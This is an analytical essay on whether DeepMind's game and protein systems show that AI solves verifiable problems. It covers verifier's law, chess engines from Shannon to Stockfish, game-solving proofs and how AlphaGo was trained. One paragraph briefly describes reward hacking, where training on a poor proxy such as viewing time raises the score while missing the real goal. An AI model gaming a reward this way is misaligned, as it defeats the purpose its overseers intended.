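# Do AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold show that AI reliably solves formalisable, verifiable problems?

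## The claim and the terms it needs

DeepMind, a research laboratory now owned by Google, built the AI systems AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold. AlphaGo plays Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) starting with only the rules. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the chemical units that form its chain. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) presents all three as one line of work and says the win at Go showed that the technology was ready for science.

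In both playing Go and predicting a protein's structure, people can write down fairly exactly what counts as an answer, and a computer can score an attempt without human judgment. Some researchers infer that AI will solve any problem with these two features. If they are right, the consequences extend well beyond board games, because mathematical proof and much of programming have both features to some degree.

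### What the proponents claim

The boldest statement comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Wei starts from an everyday observation, that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. A Sudoku can take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. Some tasks lack this asymmetry: verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. From there he proposes "verifier's law", which has two halves. The ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

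1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: verifying a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable checking: a computer can verify many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check ranks many solutions to one problem, where a cruder check would only sort them into right and wrong.

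Wei's model case is the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of unit size. A program can check whether a proposed packing is valid and measure the outer hexagon, so it can rank many attempts quickly. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches through computer code by a refined form of guess-and-check, works on problems of this type. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions "in the next few years".

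Wei cites AI benchmarks as evidence. These are the standard sets of test problems that researchers use to compare systems. He writes that most of them are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But he also notes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. So researchers picked these problems because a machine could score them and, presumably, because progress looked possible. AI's success on most of them is real evidence about problems of that kind, but weak evidence about verifiable problems that nobody turned into a benchmark because they looked hopeless.

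The fifth condition also matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. Wei concedes that most benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, but says that averaging those marks over many examples gives a continuous score. Averaging helps when a system already solves some of the examples, because its score can rise from 30% to 31%, but it doesn't help with a single open problem on which every attempt so far has scored zero.

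In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) listed three marks of a suitable problem for AI. It has a massive combinatorial search space, meaning more possible combinations than anyone could try one by one. It has a clear objective function, meaning a number to push up or down. It also has a lot of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both. In a later conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis described the same list as a way of deciding which problems suit today's techniques. A laboratory that chooses its targets this way should succeed often, but its success rate is little evidence of how AI would do on the targets it passed over.

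Wei's five conditions do not include data or simulators. In Hassabis's account, these matter because a model has to learn the structure of the search space before it can search well. Being able to check answers quickly does not guarantee that there is any such structure to learn. Factoring large numbers is the usual worry, since multiplication quickly confirms an answer but nobody has published a fast factoring method for ordinary computers. Hassabis conjectures that classical learning algorithms can efficiently model any pattern found in nature, but he also suspects that some problems cannot be solved in a practical amount of time.

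In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher who helped to found OpenAI, proposes a test that a programmer could apply directly, based on how far an AI system can practise a task. The environment has to be resettable, so that the system can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. He argues that conventional software easily automates what people can specify, whereas neural networks easily automate what people can verify. He describes a tendency for tasks to be easier to automate the more verifiable they are. Progress on less verifiable tasks, he says, depends on skills carrying over from other training, "fingers crossed", or on weaker methods such as imitation.

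Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes the amount of time people spend watching videos, alongside mathematics and code. A computer can measure viewing time, but that measurement doesn't show whether the viewers are better off. Viewing time is then a proxy, a measurable score used in place of the goal that people care about. Wei's low-noise condition should exclude bad proxies. When one gets through, training can raise the score in ways that miss the intended goal, which researchers call reward hacking.

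### Some, most or all

These writers make different versions of the claim. The weakest is that AI has solved some problems that can be stated exactly and are easy to check. One good example is enough to establish this version, which gives no basis for predicting whether AI will solve the next problem.

A middle version holds that AI solves most such problems once people put serious effort into them. Karpathy (2026) has moved towards this view. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which includes a transcript that he had an AI model clean up, he explains the uneven abilities of language models by some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". His example is the jump in chess ability between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributes to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI decided to add. Chess was just as verifiable before that decision, so verifiability alone can't explain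 the jump.

Testing the middle version would require a count of serious attempts, including failures, which are much harder to find in print than successes. A defender can also explain away any failure by saying the effort wasn't serious enough, so the claim is empty unless someone fixes in advance how much effort counts as serious.

Wei's law is the strongest version of the claim, that AI will solve every verifiable task that is possible to solve. A single counterexample would refute it, though people could dispute whether a given unsolved task was "possible to solve". His deadline of a few years makes the law easier to test, because no number of failures could refute a prediction that AI will succeed eventually. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds a similar view. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*,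 he said he was very confident about verifiable tasks but had a little uncertainty about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR (a method of editing genes) or writing a novel. Patel objected that emphasising verification suggests a doubt that the models generalise, since people get good at both sorts of task. Amodei answered that he already sees substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to the others, which is why he is almost sure about those too.

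Stretching the claim's terms can also broaden it. Wu (2026) gives an economic version in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, writing, "If it can be measured, it can be industrialized". But measuring is much easier than verifying, as viewing time illustrates. Karpathy said in 2026 that almost everything can become verifiable to some extent, and suggested using a council of language models to judge writing. Such a council would produce scores, but the low-noise condition also requires those scores to track good writing. If any score counts as verification, every problem is verifiable and the claim no longer picks out a class of problems.

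### Formalisable, verifiable, simulable

Much of the discussion conflates three properties that board games share. A problem is formalisable if people can write down its allowed moves and its goal precisely enough for a computer. It is verifiable if it has a verifier, an accurate procedure that uses few resources to check whether, or how far, a proposed solution is right. It is simulable if a computer can work out the consequences of an action without anyone trying it in the world. A closed domain, such as a board game, has complete rules and an exact simulation. Outside closed domains, a problem may have some of these three properties but not others.

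| Problem | Formalisable? | Verifiable? | Simulable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filling in a Sudoku | Yes | Yes, in one pass over the grid | Yes, though there is little to simulate |
| Winning a game of Go | Yes | Yes, once the game is over | Yes, exactly |
| Predicting a protein's structure | Mostly | Cheaply, if someone has already measured the structure | Only roughly |
| Finding a healthy diet | In part | Only after years of study | No |

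Scoring a finished game of Go shows who won, but not whether any particular move was the best one available. Confirming that would mean following up every reply in a game with about 10^170 possible positions. So Go has a fast verifier for winning a game but not for playing perfectly, even though the rules are the same.

Checking a predicted protein structure requires an experiment, which can take years. Past experiments made the problem workable. By Hassabis's account, decades of laboratory work had put about 170,000 structures into the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive, and DeepMind used these to train AlphaFold. When a structure has already been measured, researchers can compare it with a program's prediction from the sequence alone and find the error in moments. Wei describes the general approach as doing research up front to make later checking fast. A prediction for a protein that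 nobody has measured still has to be checked by experiment.

Free energy is also a possible objective, because Christian Anfinsen's thermodynamic hypothesis holds that a protein settles into the shape that minimises it. But a typical protein has an estimated 10^300 possible shapes, too many to check one by one. The table has "mostly" under formalisable because proteins move and change shape, while AlphaFold 2, the breakthrough version, essentially predicts what Hassabis calls a static snapshot.

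Wei gives the example of a diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes five seconds to propose and years to test on a general population. Before testing it, somebody also has to decide what "healthy" means, including for whom, over how many years, and how much of the other things they value people would have to give up. An open-ended problem is one whose goal or measure of success is still partly unsettled in this way.

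### How the systems learn and search

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and sends the output to the next layer. Training usually begins with random weights. An algorithm called gradient descent then repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. In Go, a policy network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, while a value network takes the same input and returns an estimate of who will win.

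Reinforcement learning applies when nobody can supply the desired output but the system's output can be scored. The system acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The reward can be very sparse. In Go it may be a single number at the end of the game, plus one for a win and minus one for a loss, so training discourages even a brilliant move if the game was lost. Such errors average out only over a great many games, which is why the proponents care so much about fast, automatic checks. Wei even equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to create an environment for reinforcement learning.

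In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and trains on the results, so its opponents improve as it does. AlphaGo learned first from human experts' games and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself, while AlphaZero learned only from self-play. Self-play requires an opponent and an exact simulator. Protein structure prediction has neither, and AlphaFold learned from measured structures instead, so the three systems have less method in common than their names suggest.

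Tree search means looking ahead through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. With *b* legal moves at each turn, looking *d* moves ahead produces *b^d* sequences, which soon becomes too many to search. For Othello, a game of flipping discs on an 8×8 board, *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) assumes about 10 moves per position and 58 moves per game, which gives roughly 10^58 possible games. Alpha-beta search reduces the work by skipping only branches that cannot change the result, so a search to the end of the game still gives an exact answer. AlphaGo used its networks to narrow the search to promising moves and to evaluate positions well before the end of the game. This takes far less computation but no longer guarantees an exact answer, because the search may never examine a winning move to which the policy network assigns a very low probability.

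### What "solved" can mean

Game theorists use "solved" strictly. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) defines three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the starting position, which is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play. A game is weakly solved when there is also a known strategy that achieves this value from the start, and strongly solved when there is a known optimal strategy from every legal position. Takizawa adds that a weak solution must run on reasonable computing resources. Without this requirement, exhaustive search would count as a solution to chess.

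Checkers is weakly solved. In 2023 Takizawa announced that Othello is too, and that it is a draw, but the claim remains contested. His program looks up its moves in a table of computed results while more than 36 squares are empty, after which Edax, an existing Othello program, calculates the rest of the game exactly. Othello programs were superhuman long before this. "Superhuman" means better than the best people under ordinary conditions of play. The best people may be far from perfect, so a superhuman program can still misplay some positions and lose to some opponents.

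Outside games, the standards for "solved" are looser. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them, which is roughly what Wei means when he calls benchmarks solved. How well saturation carries over to other questions depends on how closely they resemble the ones in the benchmark. Wei observes that this doesn't matter for problems like the hexagon puzzle, where people want one answer to one question and don't mind if the method works on nothing else. A system can therefore solve a single instance without being able to solve the class it belongs to, or do well on a class and still fail on particular members.

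The last sense, good enough for use, is the one that applies to proteins. According to the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, CASP, a long-running contest in protein structure prediction, declared in November 2020 that AlphaFold 2 had solved the problem. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis said that the average error had to be below one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom) for the predictions to be useful to experimentalists. He told Manyika that AlphaFold finds the right shape "maybe not perfectly", but closely enough for practical purposes. The accuracy needed depends on the purpose. A biologist who wants to know a protein's overall fold can tolerate errors that would ruin the work of a chemist fitting a drug molecule into a pocket on its surface.

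## Chess: superhuman play without a solved game

People were drawing lessons from chess about other well-defined problems before any computer could play a full game. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, picked chess partly because it is "sharply defined" in both its allowed moves and its goal, checkmate. He hoped a good chess program would help solve other problems, including routing telephone calls, translating languages and orchestrating a melody. He thought machines for all of these were possible "in the immediate future".

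Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and its rules force every game to end, so under perfect play each position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. In principle a computer could find out which by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves and a typical game lasts 40 moves by each side, which gives roughly 10^120 lines of play. At a million lines a second, choosing the first move would take more than 10^90 years. He also considered storing the right move for every position, but there are about 10^43 positions. He therefore aimed for skilful play rather than perfect play.

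### Minimax, alpha-beta and a hand-written score

A program that can't search to the end of the game needs some way to judge an unfinished one. Shannon proposed an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number, with higher numbers better for White:

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

Each Δ means White's count minus Black's. The first six letters stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, all weaknesses, and M stands for legal moves. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn, and everything else is equal, the score is 5 − 3 − 1 = +1. If Black also has ten more legal moves than White, the score drops to 0.

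This formula is a proxy for winning. Its scores are nearly continuous, which makes them much more useful for choosing between moves than a position's exact value, which can only be win, draw or loss. But the formula is sometimes wrong. Shannon wrote that probably any chess principle has counterexamples, and that the formula's score is meaningless halfway through an exchange of queens, when one side is a queen ahead for a single move.

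Minimax search combines the formula with looking ahead. White picks the move with the highest score, assuming that Black will then pick the reply with the lowest. Shannon illustrated this with three possible moves for White and three replies to each, where Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6. The table uses those three scores and fills in the other six with example scores.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies best |
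| --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1, +4, +3 | +1 |
| B | −7, +5, +2 | −7 |
| C | +2, −6, +8 | −6 |

White should play A. Move C offers the tempting +8, but Black would never allow it.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Reading the table from left to right, the program finds that A guarantees White +1. The first reply to B scores −7, so B is already worse than A and the program can skip the other two replies. For C, it finds the −6 on the second reply and can skip the third. In total it evaluates six positions instead of nine. The saving depends on the order of the moves, since a program that tried B first, then C, then A would have to evaluate all nine.

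In the best case, alpha-beta reduces the *b^d* positions of a full search to about *b^(d/2)*. With *b* = 30 legal moves at each turn and a depth of *d* = 6 (three moves by each side), that is 27,000 positions instead of 729 million. A good move ordering can nearly double the search depth without reducing accuracy, so programmers put a lot of effort into guessing the best move first.

### Deep Blue

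Shannon doubted that a program that searched every move to a fixed depth would play well. He called this a type A strategy and preferred type B, which searches only the promising moves but searches them more deeply. Human masters work this way. In one experiment he cites, a master looked at 44 positions before choosing a move.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms put type A ahead. Belle, which had special chess hardware, convincingly beat the selective program Chaos in a world championship playoff. The survey *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing chess knowledge. Cray Blitz, the 1983 champion, began as a selective program, but the time saved by discarding moves was often not worth the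 risk of discarding a good one.

In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999) recalls wanting to see what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster. In 1988 his team's Deep Thought, which searched around 700,000 positions a second, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Its successor at IBM, Deep Blue, used 480 custom chess chips and averaged 200 million positions a second. For comparison, Shannon had thought one million a second "very optimistic", and Schaeffer (2001) puts the human rate at two a second in *A Gamut of Games*.

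In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ over six games. An earlier version had lost to him 4–2 the year before. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, and IBM never gave Kasparov a rematch. Later programs removed the doubt. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary multiprocessor computer, beat the then champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2.

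Learning played little part in Deep Blue's victory. The Deep Blue team set out to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, plus terms for the known weaknesses of chess computers, and they set most of the weights by hand. Shannon had suggested that a second program might adjust the weights according to the results of past games, but he didn't think the available methods were practical. The most famous early victory of a machine in a closed domain came 47 years after his paper, from faster hardware and extensive expert tuning. It is therefore weak evidence that a learning system will find the solution once somebody supplies the rules and a score.

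### Stockfish and the learned evaluator

Chess programs adopted machine learning later, when they were already far stronger than people. Stockfish, a free chess program maintained by volunteers, combined alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation until August 2020. Its developers then added NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" that Yu Nasu had devised for shogi. The network's inputs record which pieces stand on which squares. A move changes only a few of those inputs, so the program can adjust the sums in the large first layer without recomputing them. Because the later layers are small, the whole network runs fast enough to evaluate millions of positions in a search.

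NNUE was still slower than the old formula. *Stockfish NNUE*, a page from the Chess Programming Wiki, reports that the change roughly halved Stockfish's search speed but made the engine at least 80 Elo points stronger. On the Elo rating scale, a player who is *D* points ahead should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of the available points, so an 80-point lead corresponds to about 61%. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports that the first full release with NNUE gained about 130 points over the previous release, which corresponds to an expected score of 68%. Here a better proxy more than made up for halving the search speed, the opposite of the lesson many people took from Belle.

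Stockfish's developers removed the last of its hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, released in 2024. They train the current network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. AlphaZero had beaten an earlier version of Stockfish.

Stockfish 18 is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, according to its developers, and can search over 500 million positions a second on the best machines. That is only about two and a half times Deep Blue's speed, and an ordinary laptop is much slower than Deep Blue. Most of the progress since 1997 must therefore have come from better evaluation and better choices about which lines to search.

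Chess programs keep improving. In the project's own tests, Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. In a game pair, the two programs play the same opening twice and swap colours. A perfect player can never lose a pair, because it has the same opening advantage in one game that its opponent has in the other. Both versions lost some pairs, so both made mistakes. Thinking time was limited, and more time would presumably have prevented some of them. But nobody can say how far either program is from perfect play, because nobody has a perfect player to compare them with.

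### What solving a game takes

Perfect play in chess is known only near the end of the game. Endgame tablebases list the exact result of every position with a given number of pieces. Programmers build them by retrograde analysis, which starts from positions where the game is over and works backwards, deriving each new result from those already in the table. The complete tables cover positions with up to seven pieces, counting both kings, while the game starts with 32.

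Checkers shows how much more work it takes to solve a game than to play it better than any human. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play leads to a draw. Their program Chinook was already much stronger than all human players by 1996, 11 years before the proof. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and the team first computed a table of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. This approach suits checkers because compulsory captures quickly reduce the number of pieces.

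A second program then searched forwards from the start of the game until it reached positions in the table. It could skip many positions, because proving that a player can hold a draw requires considering every move by the opponent but only one good reply to each. The team needed to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings, and they estimate that the forward search covered about 10^14 positions. Together with the table, that is less than one in a million of the game's possible positions.

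Leaving positions out of the proof also limits the use of this weak solution. The program will never lose from the starting position with either colour, but if its opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof may not include the winning moves. Some wins are very hard to find by searching forwards. Other researchers found a ten-piece position in the table where forcing the win takes 279 moves, counting both sides.

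Schaeffer and colleagues expected Othello to be the next game solved. To solve it, Takizawa first used the program Edax to estimate the value of nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares. He then picked out 2,587 whose estimates, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw. To confirm those estimates, he solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, in a search that covered some 1.5 × 10^18 positions. He concedes that the result only just meets the standard for a weak solution, because Edax still needs a lot of computation to finish some of the positions with 36 empty squares. His program can also miss a win after an opponent's blunder.

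The Othello proof is less firmly established than the checkers proof, important parts of which other researchers have independently verified. In November 2023 the blog Computational Complexity (2023) noted that nobody had yet refereed or independently verified the Othello result, and no independent recomputation seems to have appeared since. Takizawa has released his code and data, but repeating the computation would mean checking 1.5 × 10^18 positions. He argues that a stray hardware error would be very unlikely to change the final value.

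His later work shows how quickly stronger guarantees increase the computing resources needed. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defines a level of solution between weak and strong, which requires the exact value of every position that can arise as long as at least one player plays perfectly. A program with such a solution would exploit every blunder. Takizawa achieved this for Othello on a 6×6 board. He also tried to list every reachable position on that board, as a strong solution would require, but ran out of storage after more than four trillion.

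Chess is much further from being solved. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions between 10^40 and 10^50, roughly the square of the number for checkers, and expected the game to remain unsolved for a long time without new technology. Takizawa suggests chess could be the next major game to be solved, but says this might need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

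Chess supports the claim that AI solves verifiable problems only if "solve" means beating people. Its exact rules and unambiguous result were eventually enough for that. But chess had the same rules and goal in 1950 as in 1997, so nobody could have used them to predict when a machine would win. They didn't determine the method either, since brute force won out over the selective search Shannon preferred, and learned evaluation later replaced hand-written evaluation. Chess also had an advantage separate from verifiability, because counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning, which isn't true in Go. A finished game of Go is just as easy to score as a finished game of chess, yet beating a player of Lee Sedol's strength took a different kind of program and another 19 years after Deep Blue's match.

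## Go: how AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned to play

Go has simpler rules than chess. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a stone or connected group by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Yet deep alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation function, the combination that beat Kasparov, never produced a strong Go program.

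### Why chess methods failed

Size, the usual explanation for why Go was harder than chess for computers, can't be the whole explanation, because no computer can search every possible sequence of moves in either game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of legal moves in Go at about 250 per position and the length of a game at about 150 moves, against 35 and 80 for chess. That gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go and 10^124 in chess.

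At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, an alpha-beta search with ideal move ordering could look 12 moves ahead in chess in about nine seconds, and eight moves ahead in Go in about 20 seconds. The shallower search is a handicap, but it would still be useful if the program could judge the resulting positions.

Judging the position was the harder problem, and nobody managed to write a formula that did it well. Counting pieces helps little in Go, because all stones are alike and a large group may be strong or already doomed, depending on a fight that ends dozens of moves later. Even a ladder, one of the first capturing sequences that beginners learn, can run across the whole board.

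In the mid-2000s programmers found a partial way round the problem, called Monte Carlo tree search. The program evaluates a position by playing many quick games from it to the end and averaging the results, so it uses Go's exact final score in place of a formula. But the moves in these quick games are poor, and a position that careless players usually win from may be lost against good play. By 2015 the best programs also used policies trained to predict human moves and had reached strong amateur level.

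### Training AlphaGo

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks, which DeepMind trained in stages. DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online Go server. After three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), the network picked the human's move in 57% of unseen positions, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The team also trained a much cruder policy for the quick games. It matched the human's move only 24% of the time, but it chose a move in two microseconds, while the network needed three milliseconds.

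Imitation trains a network to predict human moves, which is only a proxy for winning. In the second stage, DeepMind therefore trained a copy of the network by reinforcement learning, over 10,000 batches of 128 games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Varying the opponent kept the copy from specialising in beating its latest version. After a day of training, the copy beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead.

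The third stage was the value network. DeepMind first trained it on the human games, but this failed because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result. The network memorised the outcomes of particular games, and its error was about twice as large on new positions (0.37) as on those it had trained on (0.19). The team then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on only one position from each. This made the two errors almost equal, at 0.234 on new positions and 0.226 on training positions. The same solution would be possible in few other fields, because it required 30 million new examples, each with a correct label that took almost no effort to produce.

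### Searching with the networks

To choose a move, AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position. Each one went through four steps:

1. Follow the most promising move at each turn until the simulation reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated.
2. Add that position to the tree, and use the policy network to give each legal move a prior probability, *P*.
3. Evaluate the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end.
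4. Go back along the path and update two numbers for each move on it: *N*, how many simulations have passed through the move, and *Q*, the average evaluation they produced.

The most promising move in the first step is the one that maximises

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where the total covers all the moves available in that position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy network likes and the search has rarely tried.

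Suppose *c* = 1 and the search has made 100 visits. A move with *Q* = 0.55, *P* = 0.40 and *N* = 60 scores 0.55 + 0.40 × 10/61, or about 0.62. A move with *Q* = 0.50, *P* = 0.10 and *N* = 5 scores 0.50 + 0.10 × 10/6, or about 0.67. The program searches the second move next, although that move's results so far are worse. If its average stays at 0.50, three more visits will shrink its bonus enough for the first move to score higher again. If those visits find a strong continuation, *Q* rises and the program keeps searching the second move.

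When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it visited most often, because a few unusual results can distort a move's average score more easily than its visit count.

The prior probabilities came from the imitation network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. In their tests on one machine, the full program had an Elo rating of 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without the quick games. The policy network without search was rated 1,517, well below the 1,929 of Crazy Stone, the best rival program. AlphaGo's strength therefore came from combining learning with search, and the search needed an exact simulator.

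### The matches

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a formal match. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Fan won two of five informal games played with less thinking time, which suggests that the program was not yet far stronger than he was.

The version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 had larger networks and ran on 48 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Two moves from that match became famous, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unusual that commentators took it for a mistake. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Lee said afterwards that the move had convinced him AlphaGo was creative. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game helped him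 to his only win.

If the policy network gave move 78 a prior that low, the selection rule could have led the search to neglect it. With *c* = 1, the bonus for an unvisited move with *P* = 0.0001 reaches 0.1 only after a million visits to the position. But AlphaGo found move 37 at the same odds, so a low prior makes a good move hard to find, not impossible. Lee's single win can't show how common such blind spots were. Opponents later found ways to beat stronger Go programs repeatedly.

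Hassabis writes that move 37 fell short of true invention, which would mean inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go rather than finding a new strategy within it. That problem is open-ended because no program can score a new game for elegance the way it can score a finished game of Go.

Five games are also a small sample. Stronger evidence came in January 2017, when a version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Later that year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

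### Was it ten years early?

DeepMind has often said that AlphaGo arrived a decade before experts expected. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, did tell *Wired* that he expected a long wait. But in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written on the eve of the Lee match, Miles Brundage, who studies the pace of AI, argued that AlphaGo's arrival was closer to trend than this suggests. He knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion. A year earlier, the game researcher Michael Bowling had told him that superhuman Go would take five years at most. And in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early.

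Yamashita's forecast is impressive, but it has the same weakness as Coulom's, because people picked out both after the event. Brundage concedes that progress slowed in the following years and that Yamashita would probably have pushed his date back if he had made the forecast again in early 2015.

Brundage also points to AlphaGo's resources. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. The largest version in DeepMind's tests used 280 GPUs, and extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. He estimated that AlphaGo with a single GPU would have been only slightly better than Crazy Stone, but this understates its lead of 270 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 83%. Still, much of the apparent leap came from DeepMind devoting far more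 resources to Go than anyone had before.

As with chess, knowing that a computer can score a finished game of Go did not help predict when one would beat the best human players. The closest of the forecasts Brundage collected was based on measured progress.

### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

Brundage also wrote that he would be more impressed if DeepMind could train AlphaGo entirely by self-play. DeepMind did so the following year. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and took only the positions of the stones as input. It used no human games, no hand-made descriptions of the board and no quick games played to the end. A single network returned the move probabilities **p** and the value *v*.

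The main change was to put tree search inside the training loop. At each turn of a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations. The share of visits that each move received gave a new set of probabilities, **π**, which was usually much better than the network's own **p**. At the end of the game the rules supplied the winner, *z*, as +1 or −1. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

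The first term is small when the network predicts the winner correctly. The second is small when its move probabilities match those from the search. The third discourages large weights. Here *θ* stands for all the weights, and *c* is a different constant from the one in the selection rule. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produce better targets for the network.

This loop eases the problem of sparse rewards. A comparison with language models comes from an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast with Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo using modern tools. Simple reinforcement learning on a language model has to work out which of 100,000 or more pieces of text led to the right answer. In AlphaGo Zero, search suggests a better choice at every move. It can do that only because the program can try a move, look at the consequences and take it back.

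AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. It used four TPUs and its opponent used 48, so more hardware during play can't explain the improvement. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, went on to beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

Most of AlphaGo Zero's gain over the Lee version came from changes other than dropping human games. Master used human games, but it had the same new learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero. In DeepMind's final tournament, the Lee version was rated 3,739, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185, so Master had made about three-quarters of the gain. The results also show that human games were unnecessary and that a program without them could end up stronger.

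Search remained essential even after training. Without lookahead, the final network was rated 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program and slightly below the version that beat Fan Hui.

Unlike Deep Blue, AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that a learning system can work out how to play well once people supply the rules and a score, at least in Go. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later tended to choose some new ones instead. It also learned in a different order from people, mastering ladders surprisingly late.

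### AlphaZero and the Stockfish matches

AlphaZero removed most of what was specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't affect play, so AlphaGo Zero could get eight training examples from each position. Chess lacks these symmetries because pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero doesn't use them. Chess also has draws, so AlphaZero estimates the expected result rather than the chance of winning. DeepMind used the same algorithm and network design, with almost identical settings, for chess, shogi and Go.

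In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after two. These times are short partly because the training used so much hardware. The full chess run took nine hours with 5,000 TPUs generating games, which would have taken a single TPU about five years. Repeated training runs reached similar strength, so the result did not depend on one lucky run. AlphaZero won 91% of its games against Elmo and 61% against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

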